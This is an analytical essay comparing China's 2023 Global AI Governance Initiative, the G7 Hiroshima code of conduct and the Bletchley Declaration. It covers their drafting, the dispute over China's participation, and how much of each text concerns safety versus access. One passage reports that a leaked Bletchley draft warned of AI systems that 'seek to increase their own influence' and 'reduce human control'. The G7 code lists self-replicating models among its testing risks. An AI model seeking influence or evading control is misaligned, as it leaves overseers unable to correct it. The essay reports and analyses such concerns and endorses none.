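# China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley Declaration compared

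## Three initiatives announced within two weeks in 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative, the Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley Declaration are three attempts to set out how governments should deal with artificial intelligence across borders. China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. On 30 October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part, published the principles and code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process. Two days later, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The 28 included China and all seven G7 members, which makes it hard to sort the three initiatives into camps.

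The three initiatives differ in who took part and in how much weight they give to safety (preventing harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents and loss of human control) and to access (the ability of countries and people to obtain, use and build AI). All three are soft law, meaning commitments that states or companies make without a legal obligation to keep them.

### From Hiroshima to Bletchley Park

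The Hiroshima AI Process is the oldest of the three and dates from the G7 summit of May 2023. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. The OECD, an economic policy body of mostly wealthy states, and the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller intergovernmental forum, were to help. The suggested topics ranged from copyright and transparency to foreign disinformation. The leaders also adopted an action plan on interoperability, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *Adopted G7 declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*. Interoperability is the degree to which work done under one set of rules, such as a test or a report, can be used under another.

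In a statement of 7 September, the G7's digital and technology ministers promised guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, and listed ten candidate principles (G7, 2023). The leaders welcomed the finished documents in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the code. Governments issued the code but addressed it mainly to companies and laboratories. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has little legal force by design. It offers "voluntary guidance", allows each jurisdiction to apply it differently, and serves as a stopgap while governments work out something more lasting.

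Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering in Beijing for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), listed eight steps to support the programme. The AI initiative gets two sentences under the fifth step, on science and technology, after a promise of more joint laboratories.

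China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised the content separately the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), under the headings of development, security and governance, and tied it to Xi's wider foreign policy programmes. Five days later Zhang (2023), China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the full text to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. This put the text before every member state without committing any of them to it. China alone issued the initiative. It is addressed to "all countries" and introduces its eleven points with "we would like to suggest the following", which makes its form closer to a proposal than a pledge.

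The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, with around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. It focused on frontier AI, which the UK government's public introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, but the threshold rises as the technology advances, so a model that qualified in 2023 does not qualify for long. The hosts concentrated on misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation largely to national governments and existing international forums.

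On the first day, the governments agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration mostly addresses the governments themselves. Its operative verbs are "we affirm" and "we resolve", and the governments resolved to cooperate, support research and keep talking. They reminded developers of frontier AI of their "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but set no rules for them. The governments also welcomed policies that could help developing countries with capacity building, meaning training, equipment and advice that help a country use and govern AI.

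### Why the three came so close together

Generative AI had drawn governments' attention to AI governance at the same time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year before the Bletchley summit. In the week the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, OpenAI's chief executive told US lawmakers that regulation was essential, Gulf Today reported in *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). Interest also followed Beijing's approval in late August of the public release of ERNIE 3.5, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, according to *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

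American controls on chip exports explain the wording of China's initiative better than its timing. On 17 October, the day before Xi spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling China the advanced chips used to train and run AI. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) sets out the changes. The new rules added a limit on "performance density" so that manufacturers could not design chips to slip under the old threshold. They also required a licence for sales to any company, anywhere in the world, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Unlike soft law, these rules are legally binding, and an exporter who ships a controlled chip without the required licence breaks the law.

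Chatham House, in *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), pointed to the one-day gap and read China's opposition to barriers and "unilateral coercive measures" as an apparent nod to the American rules. The reading is plausible, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because governments do not normally draft an eleven-point diplomatic text overnight. The first version of the controls dated from October 2022, so Chinese officials had had a year to form the objection. Xi made the same complaint about trade in general in his speech, where he opposed "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling". Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who led China's delegation at Bletchley, said in the opening session that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference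 to the chip rules in an interview for *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023).

The timing was partly a matter of scheduling. The G7 had set itself a year-end deadline, and the British government had scheduled its summit for the start of November. The UK also belongs to the G7, whose leaders said on 30 October that they looked forward to the summit. Neither the G7 documents nor the Bletchley Declaration can have begun as a response to Xi's speech. The G7 ministers had published their ten candidate principles almost six weeks before it, and on 19 October Fortune (2023) published a Bloomberg report that the governments due to attend the summit already had a draft of the Bletchley text. Influence in the other direction is harder to rule out. China's initiative opposed "forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI,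 and by October Chinese officials had had two months to watch other governments argue about whether to include China in the talks.

### The dispute over inviting China

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit in June. By August Japan, which held the G7 presidency, had objected to inviting China. Global Times, in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), relayed a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Tokyo thought it was too early to bring China into top-level talks before the G7 had reached some consensus of its own. Global Times is a Chinese state-run paper with an interest in showing the G7 divided, but Nikkei got the story from Japanese and British government sources. Bradford (2023), writing in September, described a choice between inviting China and limiting the summit to the G7 and other states committed to liberal democracy.

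Britain invited China to the summit. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that the country could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. The timing was awkward because news had recently broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and fellow Conservative, asked him to reconsider in a letter quoted by The Independent, writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, answered his critics on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers.

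The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Truss doubted that China would keep its word, while Sunak and Cleverly wanted China in the discussion. Including China carried little risk because the declaration had no legal force and little in it depended on Chinese compliance. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, told City A.M. that the summit would deal with safety and not with technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies (*UK minister: Include China in AI summit for ‘safety of species’*). China accepted, but in the last week before the summit Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was still telling the BBC that ministers would wait and see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*.

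On 1 November Wu shared the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip rules two weeks earlier, and China joined the declaration. Accounts differ on whether China took part in the second day. Sunak chaired a smaller session for representatives his government called "like-minded", and announced an agreement to work together on testing new AI models before release. VOA listed the United States, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia among those involved, and reported that China took no part that day. The Chinese science ministry said Wu had attended, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), although Britain did not list him and he was missing from the official photograph. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The lack of a denial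 gives the Chinese account some weight, but it still rests on the ministry's word. It is clearer that China did not back the testing agreement, though the ministry would not say why.

### What "bloc" would have to mean

Officials and commentators were talking in terms of camps well before October. After the Hiroshima summit, a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned the Japanese ambassador, and Shi's *China hits out at Japan over G7 summit* reported Beijing's charge that a US-led bloc was engaged in "camp confrontation". Xi told the Belt and Road Forum that "bloc politics are not a choice for us". A Chinese security expert complained to Global Times that "like-minded" countries were forming a "small circle" without China. The G7's ministers did speak of "like-minded partners" in September, and in a later statement they presented the Hiroshima process as a sign that "democracies can act quickly".

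Such rhetoric is not enough to establish whether blocs exist. The word "bloc" would be accurate only if membership were exclusive, the rules were incompatible or the institutions were rivals.

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside every G7 member, which is evidence that joining one grouping does not keep a state out of the others, either through a formal rule or through prohibitive political consequences. The restricted session on 2 November is some evidence that membership is exclusive in this sense.

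Two sets of rules are incompatible if a developer or a government cannot follow one without breaking the other, or if a test that satisfies one is worthless under the other. Berry had this in mind when he told City A.M. that the world could not have "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and a different one everywhere else. Soft law makes direct conflict unlikely, particularly as all three initiatives leave room for national differences. Friction is more likely in technical standards or in countries' own binding laws.

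Rival institutions would do the same job and compete for members, money and authority. In November 2023, governments mostly just differed over which institutions they preferred. China supported talks within the UN framework on a new international institution, while the G7 worked through the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Britain had just launched an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and had arranged for South Korea and France to host further summits. China has since gone further, with a treaty body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement dates from July 2026.

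These conditions need not occur together. A state could belong to two groupings whose rules conflict, and two competing organisations could adopt much the same rules. "Bloc" may therefore be right in one sense and wrong in another.

### The kinds of evidence

The texts of the three initiatives are the easiest evidence to obtain and the easiest to read too much into. They show what governments were willing to endorse, and diplomats often choose vague wording so that more governments will endorse it. Membership lists show who joined, but not what joining required of them or whether they acted on it. Because China's initiative was one government's proposal, it came with no list of signatories, so anyone measuring its support needs other evidence, such as votes in the UN.

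What each initiative has produced since 2023 is a better guide to how seriously its backers take it, but much of this record comes from the participants. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government's statement to the UK Parliament, says the summit "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety", a claim one would expect from the host. Records of standards work and negotiations come closest to showing whether states from different groupings can work together in practice. They are also the least complete, because much of the work happens in private. Published accounts of Bletchley's second day disagree even on whether the Chinese delegate was there.

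## What the three texts ask for, and of whom

The three texts open in much the same way, with the opportunities of AI followed by its risks. This pairing is close to standard in AI diplomacy, so it is weak evidence of deeper agreement. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found it across international AI documents, including the Bletchley Declaration. The texts differ in whom they assign tasks to. China assigns them mainly to states, the G7 to developers, and the governments at Bletchley to themselves, apart from a single paragraph on developers.

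Where one text lacks a clause that another contains, the gap may reflect its audience rather than an objection to the clause. There is little reason to cover relations between armies in a code for developers, or to specify a watermark in a proposal to heads of government.

### China's eleven points

Five of the eleven points in the text that Zhang sent to the UN concern relations between countries. China asks states to respect one another's sovereignty and laws when they supply AI abroad. It asks them to align AI with a list of common values, to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it, and to show restraint in military uses, "especially major countries", a phrase that must include China itself. It says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes groups that hinder others from doing so. It wants countries to decide by consensus. It also asks for a stronger voice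 and practical help for developing countries, and supports talks on a UN institution for AI.

Another five points deal mostly with what governments would do at home. They would set up testing by level of risk, pass laws on privacy and data security, prevent discrimination, create ethics reviews, and develop technology for governing AI, including AI tools that guard against AI risks. The remaining point, which comes first in the text, sets the general aim of a "people-centered approach", with support for work on issues such as climate change and biodiversity.

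Most points in China's Global AI Governance Initiative begin with "we should", without making clear who is responsible. Only one sentence clearly names AI developers. There, China asks "R&D entities" to make their systems more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and keep AI under human control at all times. The sovereignty clause does not mention companies, though it would also apply largely to them because they sell most AI products abroad.

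In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Wang (2026) criticised China's proposals for paying little attention to anyone outside government. That is only partly fair to the 2023 text, in which China welcomes contributions from companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals but gives them no defined role. China is not unusual in this. Natorski argues that states keep the decisive say in AI diplomacy generally, even in forums that admit companies and campaigners.

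The Chinese and English versions differ in meaning in at least three places. Under the Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, suppliers of AI to another country should also accept that country's legal jurisdiction. The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and the text Zhang sent to the UN both omit this. In Chinese, the clause against manipulating opinion abroad refers to the use of technological advantages in AI, which points more directly at the leading AI powers. The Chinese text also opposes only "malicious" (恶意) obstruction of other countries' AI development and of the supply chain. This narrows the complaint, since a government can always argue that its own restrictions have a legitimate purpose. The UN document gives English as its original language, so UN translators did not introduce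 the omissions. Diplomats who read only the English saw a weaker clause on sovereignty and a broader one on obstruction.

### The G7's eleven actions

The G7 published its advice to developers in two versions. The shorter one, the Guiding Principles, is available in AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The longer one, the Code of Conduct, has almost the same eleven headings, with much more detail under them.

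*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) sorts the actions into three groups. Six concern risk management. Developers should test systems before and after release, watch for misuse, publish their risk management policies, secure their models against theft, label AI-generated content, and take care over training data, personal data and intellectual property. Two concern openness. Developers should publish reports on what each significant new system can and cannot do, and share information about incidents with other companies, governments and researchers. In the remaining three, the G7 asks developers to prioritise safety research, direct AI towards problems such as climate change, health and education, and help write technical standards.

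The code goes furthest beyond the principles on testing. In both documents the G7 recommends internal and independent external testing, for example by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The code adds seven kinds of risk to look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; control of physical systems; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias; threats to democratic values; and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

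The code is detailed but loosely worded. It uses qualifiers such as "as appropriate" throughout, and often encourages organisations to act rather than using "should". A few sentences state that organisations "commit" to something, which can only be true of developers that have endorsed the code. Governments take on little themselves. The G7 promised to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI on ways to monitor developers, and reminded states that they "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law". A voluntary code can still acquire some legal force. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that private contracts can refer to one, and that it can influence court decisions on liability.

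### Bletchley's two-part agenda

The Bletchley Declaration is narrower in subject than the other two texts. It covers frontier AI, which the participants extended to include specialised systems whose capabilities could be as harmful. In the version on the UK government website, they attribute the substantial risks to misuse and loss of control, the hosts' two main concerns. They are most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that make disinformation worse. They say the risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

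Their agenda has two parts. The governments would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, with the support of an international research network. They would also build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each government writes its own rules and collaborates "as appropriate". These policies would include more transparency from developers, better ways of measuring and testing models, and more expertise inside government. The declaration sets no deadline for either part and creates no body to carry them out.

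The paragraph on developers is firmly worded but vague. It mentions safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", but does not specify which tests to run or what a developer should do after a bad result. Developers took part directly in the smaller session on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, none of them Chinese.

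### The clauses side by side

The table compares the clauses that matter most to whether the three texts are compatible. Its last column shows whether the texts disagree, agree in different words, or at least one does not address the point.

| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | G7 Code of Conduct | Bletchley Declaration | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty and non-interference | Respect other states' sovereignty and laws; no interference in their internal affairs | No clause on sovereignty; jurisdictions may apply the code differently | No clause on sovereignty; policies may differ with national circumstances | Agreement on national variation; disagreement where local law conflicts with rights |
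| Human rights | Phrase absent; respect for the "rights and interests of humanity" | Developers should respect human rights; states must meet their legal obligations | Protection of human rights "needs to be addressed" | Disagreement over meaning and priority |
| Democracy | One of six common values | Developers should respect democracy and not undermine democratic values | Absent | Same word, different meanings |
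| Testing | A system of tests by level of risk | Internal and independent external tests for seven kinds of risk | Tests by developers; testing tools and public expertise | Agreement, in different detail |
| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | No general clause; tests for self-replicating models | Human oversight; concern about loss of control | Agreement in different words |
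| Privacy | Laws to protect privacy; no illegal collection of data | Safeguards for personal data; privacy policies | Privacy "needs to be addressed" | Agreement in general terms |
| Content labelling | Absent; opposes disinformation | Watermarks or similar methods where feasible | Absent; notes the risk of deceptive content | Silence |
| Military use | A "prudent and responsible attitude" | Absent | Absent | Silence |
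| Role of the UN | Supports talks on a UN institution for AI | Cites UN goals and principles; monitoring through the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI | Cites UN goals; works through existing forums | Different preferences |
| Exclusive groups | Opposes groups and coercive measures that obstruct others | Absent | Promises to widen cooperation | Disagreement with policies outside the texts |

### Agreements and silences

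The three texts agree most clearly on the need for testing, but they differ on who should do it. The G7 wants developers to test their own systems and to bring in independent testers. The Bletchley governments also expect developers to test their systems, and intend to build up their own ability to check them. China proposes a testing system but does not state whether companies, governments or an international body would run it.

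China's wording on human control is the firmest of the three. *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) had already called for safety and human control at the UN Security Council in July, before the Initiative came out in October. The Bletchley governments express a similar worry about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The G7 has no general clause on human control, but a developer that tests whether a model can copy itself is testing for one way of losing control.

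All three texts also cover misuse. China names dangerous users: terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal groups. The G7 and the Bletchley governments concentrate on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking. Either approach would cover a terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen, but a government can stretch "extreme forces" to include peaceful opponents, which is harder to do with a list of capabilities.

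All three texts support privacy in general terms. China's initiative opposes "illegal collection and use of personal information", and the G7 asks developers to prevent systems from revealing confidential data. Neither directly addresses what a government may collect under its own laws. The word "illegal" excludes surveillance that has a legal basis. The G7's reminder about human rights law could apply to such surveillance, but only indirectly.

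China's call for countries to share AI technology on open-source terms conflicts little with the G7's request that developers guard model weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. The G7 code is meant to prevent theft and unsanctioned release, and it leaves developers free to publish their own weights.

All three texts allow for national differences, and China asks for "full respect" for them. This may be their most lasting point of agreement because it doesn't require anyone to change their practices.

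Only the G7 code calls for developers to label AI-generated material so that users can recognise it. The labels should include data that identifies the model or service, but need not identify the user. China's initiative and the Bletchley Declaration both raise the problem of deceptive content, but neither proposes or opposes labelling.

Only China's initiative mentions military use, in a clause that names no weapon and sets no limit. That clause has been a poor guide to China's later choices. In September 2024, Wang reports, China declined to endorse a blueprint for responsible military AI that dozens of countries backed at a summit in Seoul. China and the United States both stayed out of a joint declaration at the next summit, in Spain in early 2026. The G7 and Bletchley texts don't show where the governments behind them stood on military AI, and the American refusal in Spain is a reason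 not to infer their positions from the rest of the language.

### Sovereignty and human rights

The most serious disagreement is over what a company should do when a country's law conflicts with the rights of people who live there. Under China's initiative, the company should "strictly abide by" local law and, in the Chinese version, accept the local courts' jurisdiction. Under the G7 process, developers should comply with applicable law, but they should also respect human rights and should not deploy systems in ways that "undermine democratic values". The G7 also refers companies to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company facing such a conflict should look for ways to honour human rights. If a country bans criticism of the government, a company that makes its chatbot censor such criticism there therefore follows China's text but arguably breaches the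 G7's.

China's own 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to "adhere to core socialist values", as Wang notes, and to prevent content that incites subversion of state power.

Wang argues that sovereignty clauses of this kind make state authority the first test for digital services that cross borders, ahead of international human rights standards. The same clause also has a more benign use, because it would require Chinese exporters to obey foreign privacy and safety laws, and a European regulator could quote it to a Chinese company. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reads the initiative as a whole more favorably, as a sign of Chinese interest in cooperation on risk and concern about equal access to AI. Wang quotes the clause on sovereignty and jurisdiction, while the 2024 work quotes the clauses on testing, open source and a UN institution. Both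 readings are accurate about the passages they cover, and a government can want both things, but Wang's evidence is more relevant to the narrower question of rights.

The initiative's vocabulary partly supports Wang. It never uses the phrase "human rights" (人权). In the Chinese text, the ordinary word for rights (权利) applies only to countries, which have equal rights to develop and govern AI. Humanity and "various groups" have 权益, a looser term meaning rights and interests. The clauses on privacy and on discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender do give individuals some protection, but they are narrower than the G7's reference to human rights and due process in general.

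China accepted more at Bletchley, where the declaration mentions human rights three times, though in mild terms. The governments "welcome" efforts to protect human rights and recognise that this protection "needs to be addressed", whereas the G7 told states that they "must abide" by their obligations. China could endorse the Bletchley wording without giving up anything it had written about sovereignty.

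China and the G7 both include the word "democracy" in their own texts, but the Bletchley Declaration, which all of them endorsed, leaves it out. China's initiative lists "humanity's common values" as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. An official website, China Diplomacy (2025), describes peace and development as the "common cause", equity and justice as the "common ideal", and democracy and freedom as the "common pursuit". On this account, democracy is an aspiration, and a government can claim to be pursuing it without meeting any particular standard.

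Decoding China, a dictionary of official Chinese political language compiled by outside specialists, argues more bluntly that the Communist Party has kept words such as democracy and freedom but redefined them so that they no longer threaten its hold on power. It contrasts Xi's appeals to these values at the UN with a 2019 article in the Party's leading theoretical journal, in which he rejected constitutionalism, the separation of powers and judicial independence as Western models.

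Chinese officials also use "democracy" to describe relations between states, as when they call for more democracy at the UN. In June 2023, Global Times quoted a speaker who applied this idea to AI and called for "consultative democracy" in its global governance. Some Chinese scholars openly state the wider ambition. The abstract of *Common Values of Humanity* describes these values as partly an "orientation" and says that China's own orientation can become humanity's.

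The G7 code uses "democracy" differently, to mean a feature of societies that AI can damage, for instance through disinformation. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the shared word for a common answer on whether a political chatbot was acceptable.

### "Human-centric" and "people-centered"

China joined the other governments at Bletchley in calling for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The G7 asks developers to respect "human-centricity", and China's own initiative uses the term "people-centered". None of the three texts defines its term, so readers have to infer the meaning from context. The G7 lists human-centricity alongside the rule of law, due process and democracy, which suggests that it includes people's rights against whoever uses AI on them.

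China's phrase "people-centered" translates 以人为本, roughly "putting people first", a Party slogan since the early 2000s. Decoding China's *People-centred* explains that official usage blurs the distinction between the individual, the people as a collective, and nationality. China also uses the phrase abroad to criticise a human rights system that concentrates on individuals. The initiative's opening point fits this account because it makes "ensuring social security" a precondition of people-centered AI, and the Chinese term (社会安全) means the security of society, not welfare payments. But the clause also makes respect for people's rights and interests a precondition, so it does not simply put order first.

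*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reaches a compatible view from different evidence. It finds that China, the United States and the EU share common ground on transparency, safety and fairness, but that the Americans and Europeans tend to prioritize individual rights, while China gives more weight to economic competitiveness and the interests of society. The Chinese documents behind that finding date from 2019 and 2021, so they are better evidence about Chinese policy in general than about one phrase from October 2023.

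The difference would matter if, for example, a city installed face recognition to catch thieves. On an individual reading of "human-centric", officials would need to justify scanning every passer-by who has done nothing wrong, while on a collective reading, a fall in crime could be enough to make the system people-centered.

Readers cannot tell from the English wording which reading a government has in mind. Chinese state media now describe China's own rules as "human-centric", the same adjective the G7 uses. In May 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), about a Chinese technical guideline on AI ethics and safety.

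### Exclusive groups and the role of the UN

China's objection to "exclusive groups" is aimed at policies outside the three texts, above all American controls on chips. No government defends such groups in the texts themselves. On the day of the launch, *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, made the target explicit by contrasting the initiative with an American "blockade". The complaint also extended to rule-making. The speaker Global Times had quoted in June objected to plans for an AI code of conduct "that excludes China".

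The G7's code fits that description in one respect, since China had no part in writing it. But the code does not restrict by nationality, so a Chinese laboratory could follow it, and it does not limit other countries' AI development. The Bletchley governments moved further towards China's position by promising to broaden their cooperation "with further countries". Based on the texts alone, China's dispute with the G7's code is much weaker than its dispute with American trade policy.

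The texts express different preferences about the UN's role. China supports talks on a new UN institution without committing to a particular design, and the Bletchley governments referred to "existing international fora", a phrase vague enough for all of them to accept. Both positions are compatible with the G7's reliance on the OECD, because a UN institution could operate while the OECD monitored developers. They would conflict only if governments had to choose where to send their money and experts.

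### Drafts, motives and compliance

A leaked draft shows some of how the Bletchley Declaration changed during negotiation. The draft, dated 16 October, referred to catastrophic harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2023). The final text kept the warning of catastrophic harm but changed the phrase to "most significant capabilities". The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) reported that the draft also described AI systems that could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". Neither phrase is in the declaration, which refers instead to "issues of control".

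Somebody, then, wanted a less vivid picture of AI as an agent with aims of its own. The leaked passages do not show who, or what any government received in return for agreeing to a change. China had just published the firmest clause on human control of the three texts, which is a reason to doubt that it objected. Other governments may have found the language speculative, or the hosts may have cut it themselves to avoid an argument.

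The motives behind the texts are also hard to determine. China's opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" could reflect a belief in fair trade or its own interest as a country that was losing access to chips, and the wording would be the same either way. The G7's language on democracy is similarly ambiguous. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who both work at Japanese universities and want the process to succeed, present the G7's democratic membership as a strength that the UN and the AI Safety Summit lack. A Chinese official could read the same argument as an admission that the G7 is a closed club.

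Judging compliance requires evidence from outside the texts, and some of it is awkward for China. The initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion in other countries. Wang cites research by the China Media Project on a local-language chatbot in Uganda that its developers adapted from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. One chatbot is weak evidence of a deliberate policy, and the bias may have carried over from the rules that Chinese developers follow at home. If so, a company could produce the effect that China's initiative condemns just by obeying Chinese law and selling its model abroad.

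## How much of each text concerns safety, and how much concerns access

People often describe the Western texts as dealing with safety and the Chinese one with access, but China's initiative is also cited in work on AI risk. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), one of the few papers to discuss all three texts, comes close to the usual division, singling out the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration for their attention to general-purpose AI and describing China's initiative as stressing openness and inclusivity. *From innovation to deployment*, an opinion piece in Internet Policy Review, argues that China's approach could speed up digital inclusion in the Global South. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute concerned mainly with loss of control over AI, cites the initiative in an overview of Chinese statements on AI risk. The three texts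 are short enough that much of the question can be settled by counting how much of each concerns safety and how much concerns access.

### Counting points

The table sorts China's eleven points, the G7's eleven actions and the Bletchley Declaration's ten paragraphs into five categories, according to the subject that takes up most of each item's words. Safety includes developers' duties to manage or report on risk. Access is a broad category that includes using AI for development and public benefit. Process covers how governments cooperate and how standards are developed.

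| Category | Global AI Governance Initiative | G7 Code of Conduct | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 (points 3, 5, 10) | 8 (actions 1 to 8) | 4 (paragraphs 4, 7, 8, 9) |
| Access | 2 (points 4, 11) | 1 (action 9) | 2 (paragraphs 2, 6) |
| Rights and ethics | 4 (points 1, 6, 7, 8) | 1 (action 11) | 2 (paragraphs 1, 3) |
| Sovereignty | 1 (point 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Process | 1 (point 9) | 1 (action 10) | 2 (paragraphs 5, 10) |

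By this count, the shorthand fits the G7 but not China. The Chinese text has more points on safety than on access, and more on rights and ethics than on either. The Bletchley Declaration has as many paragraphs on access as the Chinese text has points on access.

Several of these passages could be classified differently. China's point 3 opens with common values, but 51 of its 83 words are about misuse and military AI. Point 10, on technology for governing AI, could count as process, which would leave safety and access tied at two each. In actions 3 and 4, the G7 asks developers to publish reports and share information about incidents. If those count as process, the code's safety total falls from eight to six, still more than half. Bletchley's fifth paragraph begins with risk but is mostly about how governments should cooperate, and counting it as safety would raise that total to five.

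### Counting words

Counting points gives a one-sentence point the same weight as a long one, so the next table sorts the texts by sentence and treats each list item as a sentence. It leaves out the preambles of the Chinese and G7 texts. For the Chinese text, it uses the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Category | Global AI Governance Initiative (about 700 words) | G7 Code of Conduct (about 1,900 words) | Bletchley Declaration (about 1,100 words) |
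|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 21% | 74% | 47% |
| Access, broad | 25% | 7% | 17% |
| Access, strict | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| Rights and ethics | 32% | 13% | 13% |
| Sovereignty | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Process | 15% | 6% | 23% |

The "strict" row includes only those sentences from the broad row that are about obtaining, using or building AI. It excludes general hopes that AI will help with problems such as climate change.

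Access now takes up slightly more of the Chinese text than safety does, because the two points on access are the longest of the eleven. The contrast between the texts is much sharper in the strict row, where access has about four times the share in the Chinese text that it has in the Bletchley Declaration, and about seven times its share in the G7 text. That row excludes nearly all of the Bletchley Declaration's second paragraph, which lists good uses for AI but doesn't mention who would have access to it. This leaves the sentence in paragraph 6 on capacity building in developing countries.

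China's initiative is more about access than the other two are, but access takes up at most a quarter of it. The G7 figure is due in good part to the code being written for AI developers. The amount of space a text gives a topic is also a poor guide to commitment. China's sentence on assistance to developing countries begins "Efforts should be made" and includes no sum, date or donor.

Searching for single words is quicker but gives worse results. The G7 code uses the word "access" four times, each time about restricting it, for instance by limiting who can reach a model's weights. China's English text never uses the word, although it covers access the most. "Safety" appears 14 times in the G7 code, 12 times in the body of the UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration, and never in the official English text of China's initiative.

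### One Chinese word for safety and security

That absence comes partly from translation. The Chinese original uses 安全 (anquan), which can mean either safety or security, six times, and the official English translates it as "security" or "secure" every time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that this ambiguity often makes it unclear which kinds of extreme risk Chinese speakers have in mind.

Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's cybersecurity school, explains in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* what is lost when the Chinese word anquan is used for both safety and security. In engineering, safety roughly means that a system does not harm its surroundings, while security means that threats in its surroundings do not harm the system. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car. An attacker bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security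 failure invalidates the claim that the car is safe. If reviewers work from documents that use anquan for both, they may recheck the list of driving hazards and never ask how the car verifies its updates.

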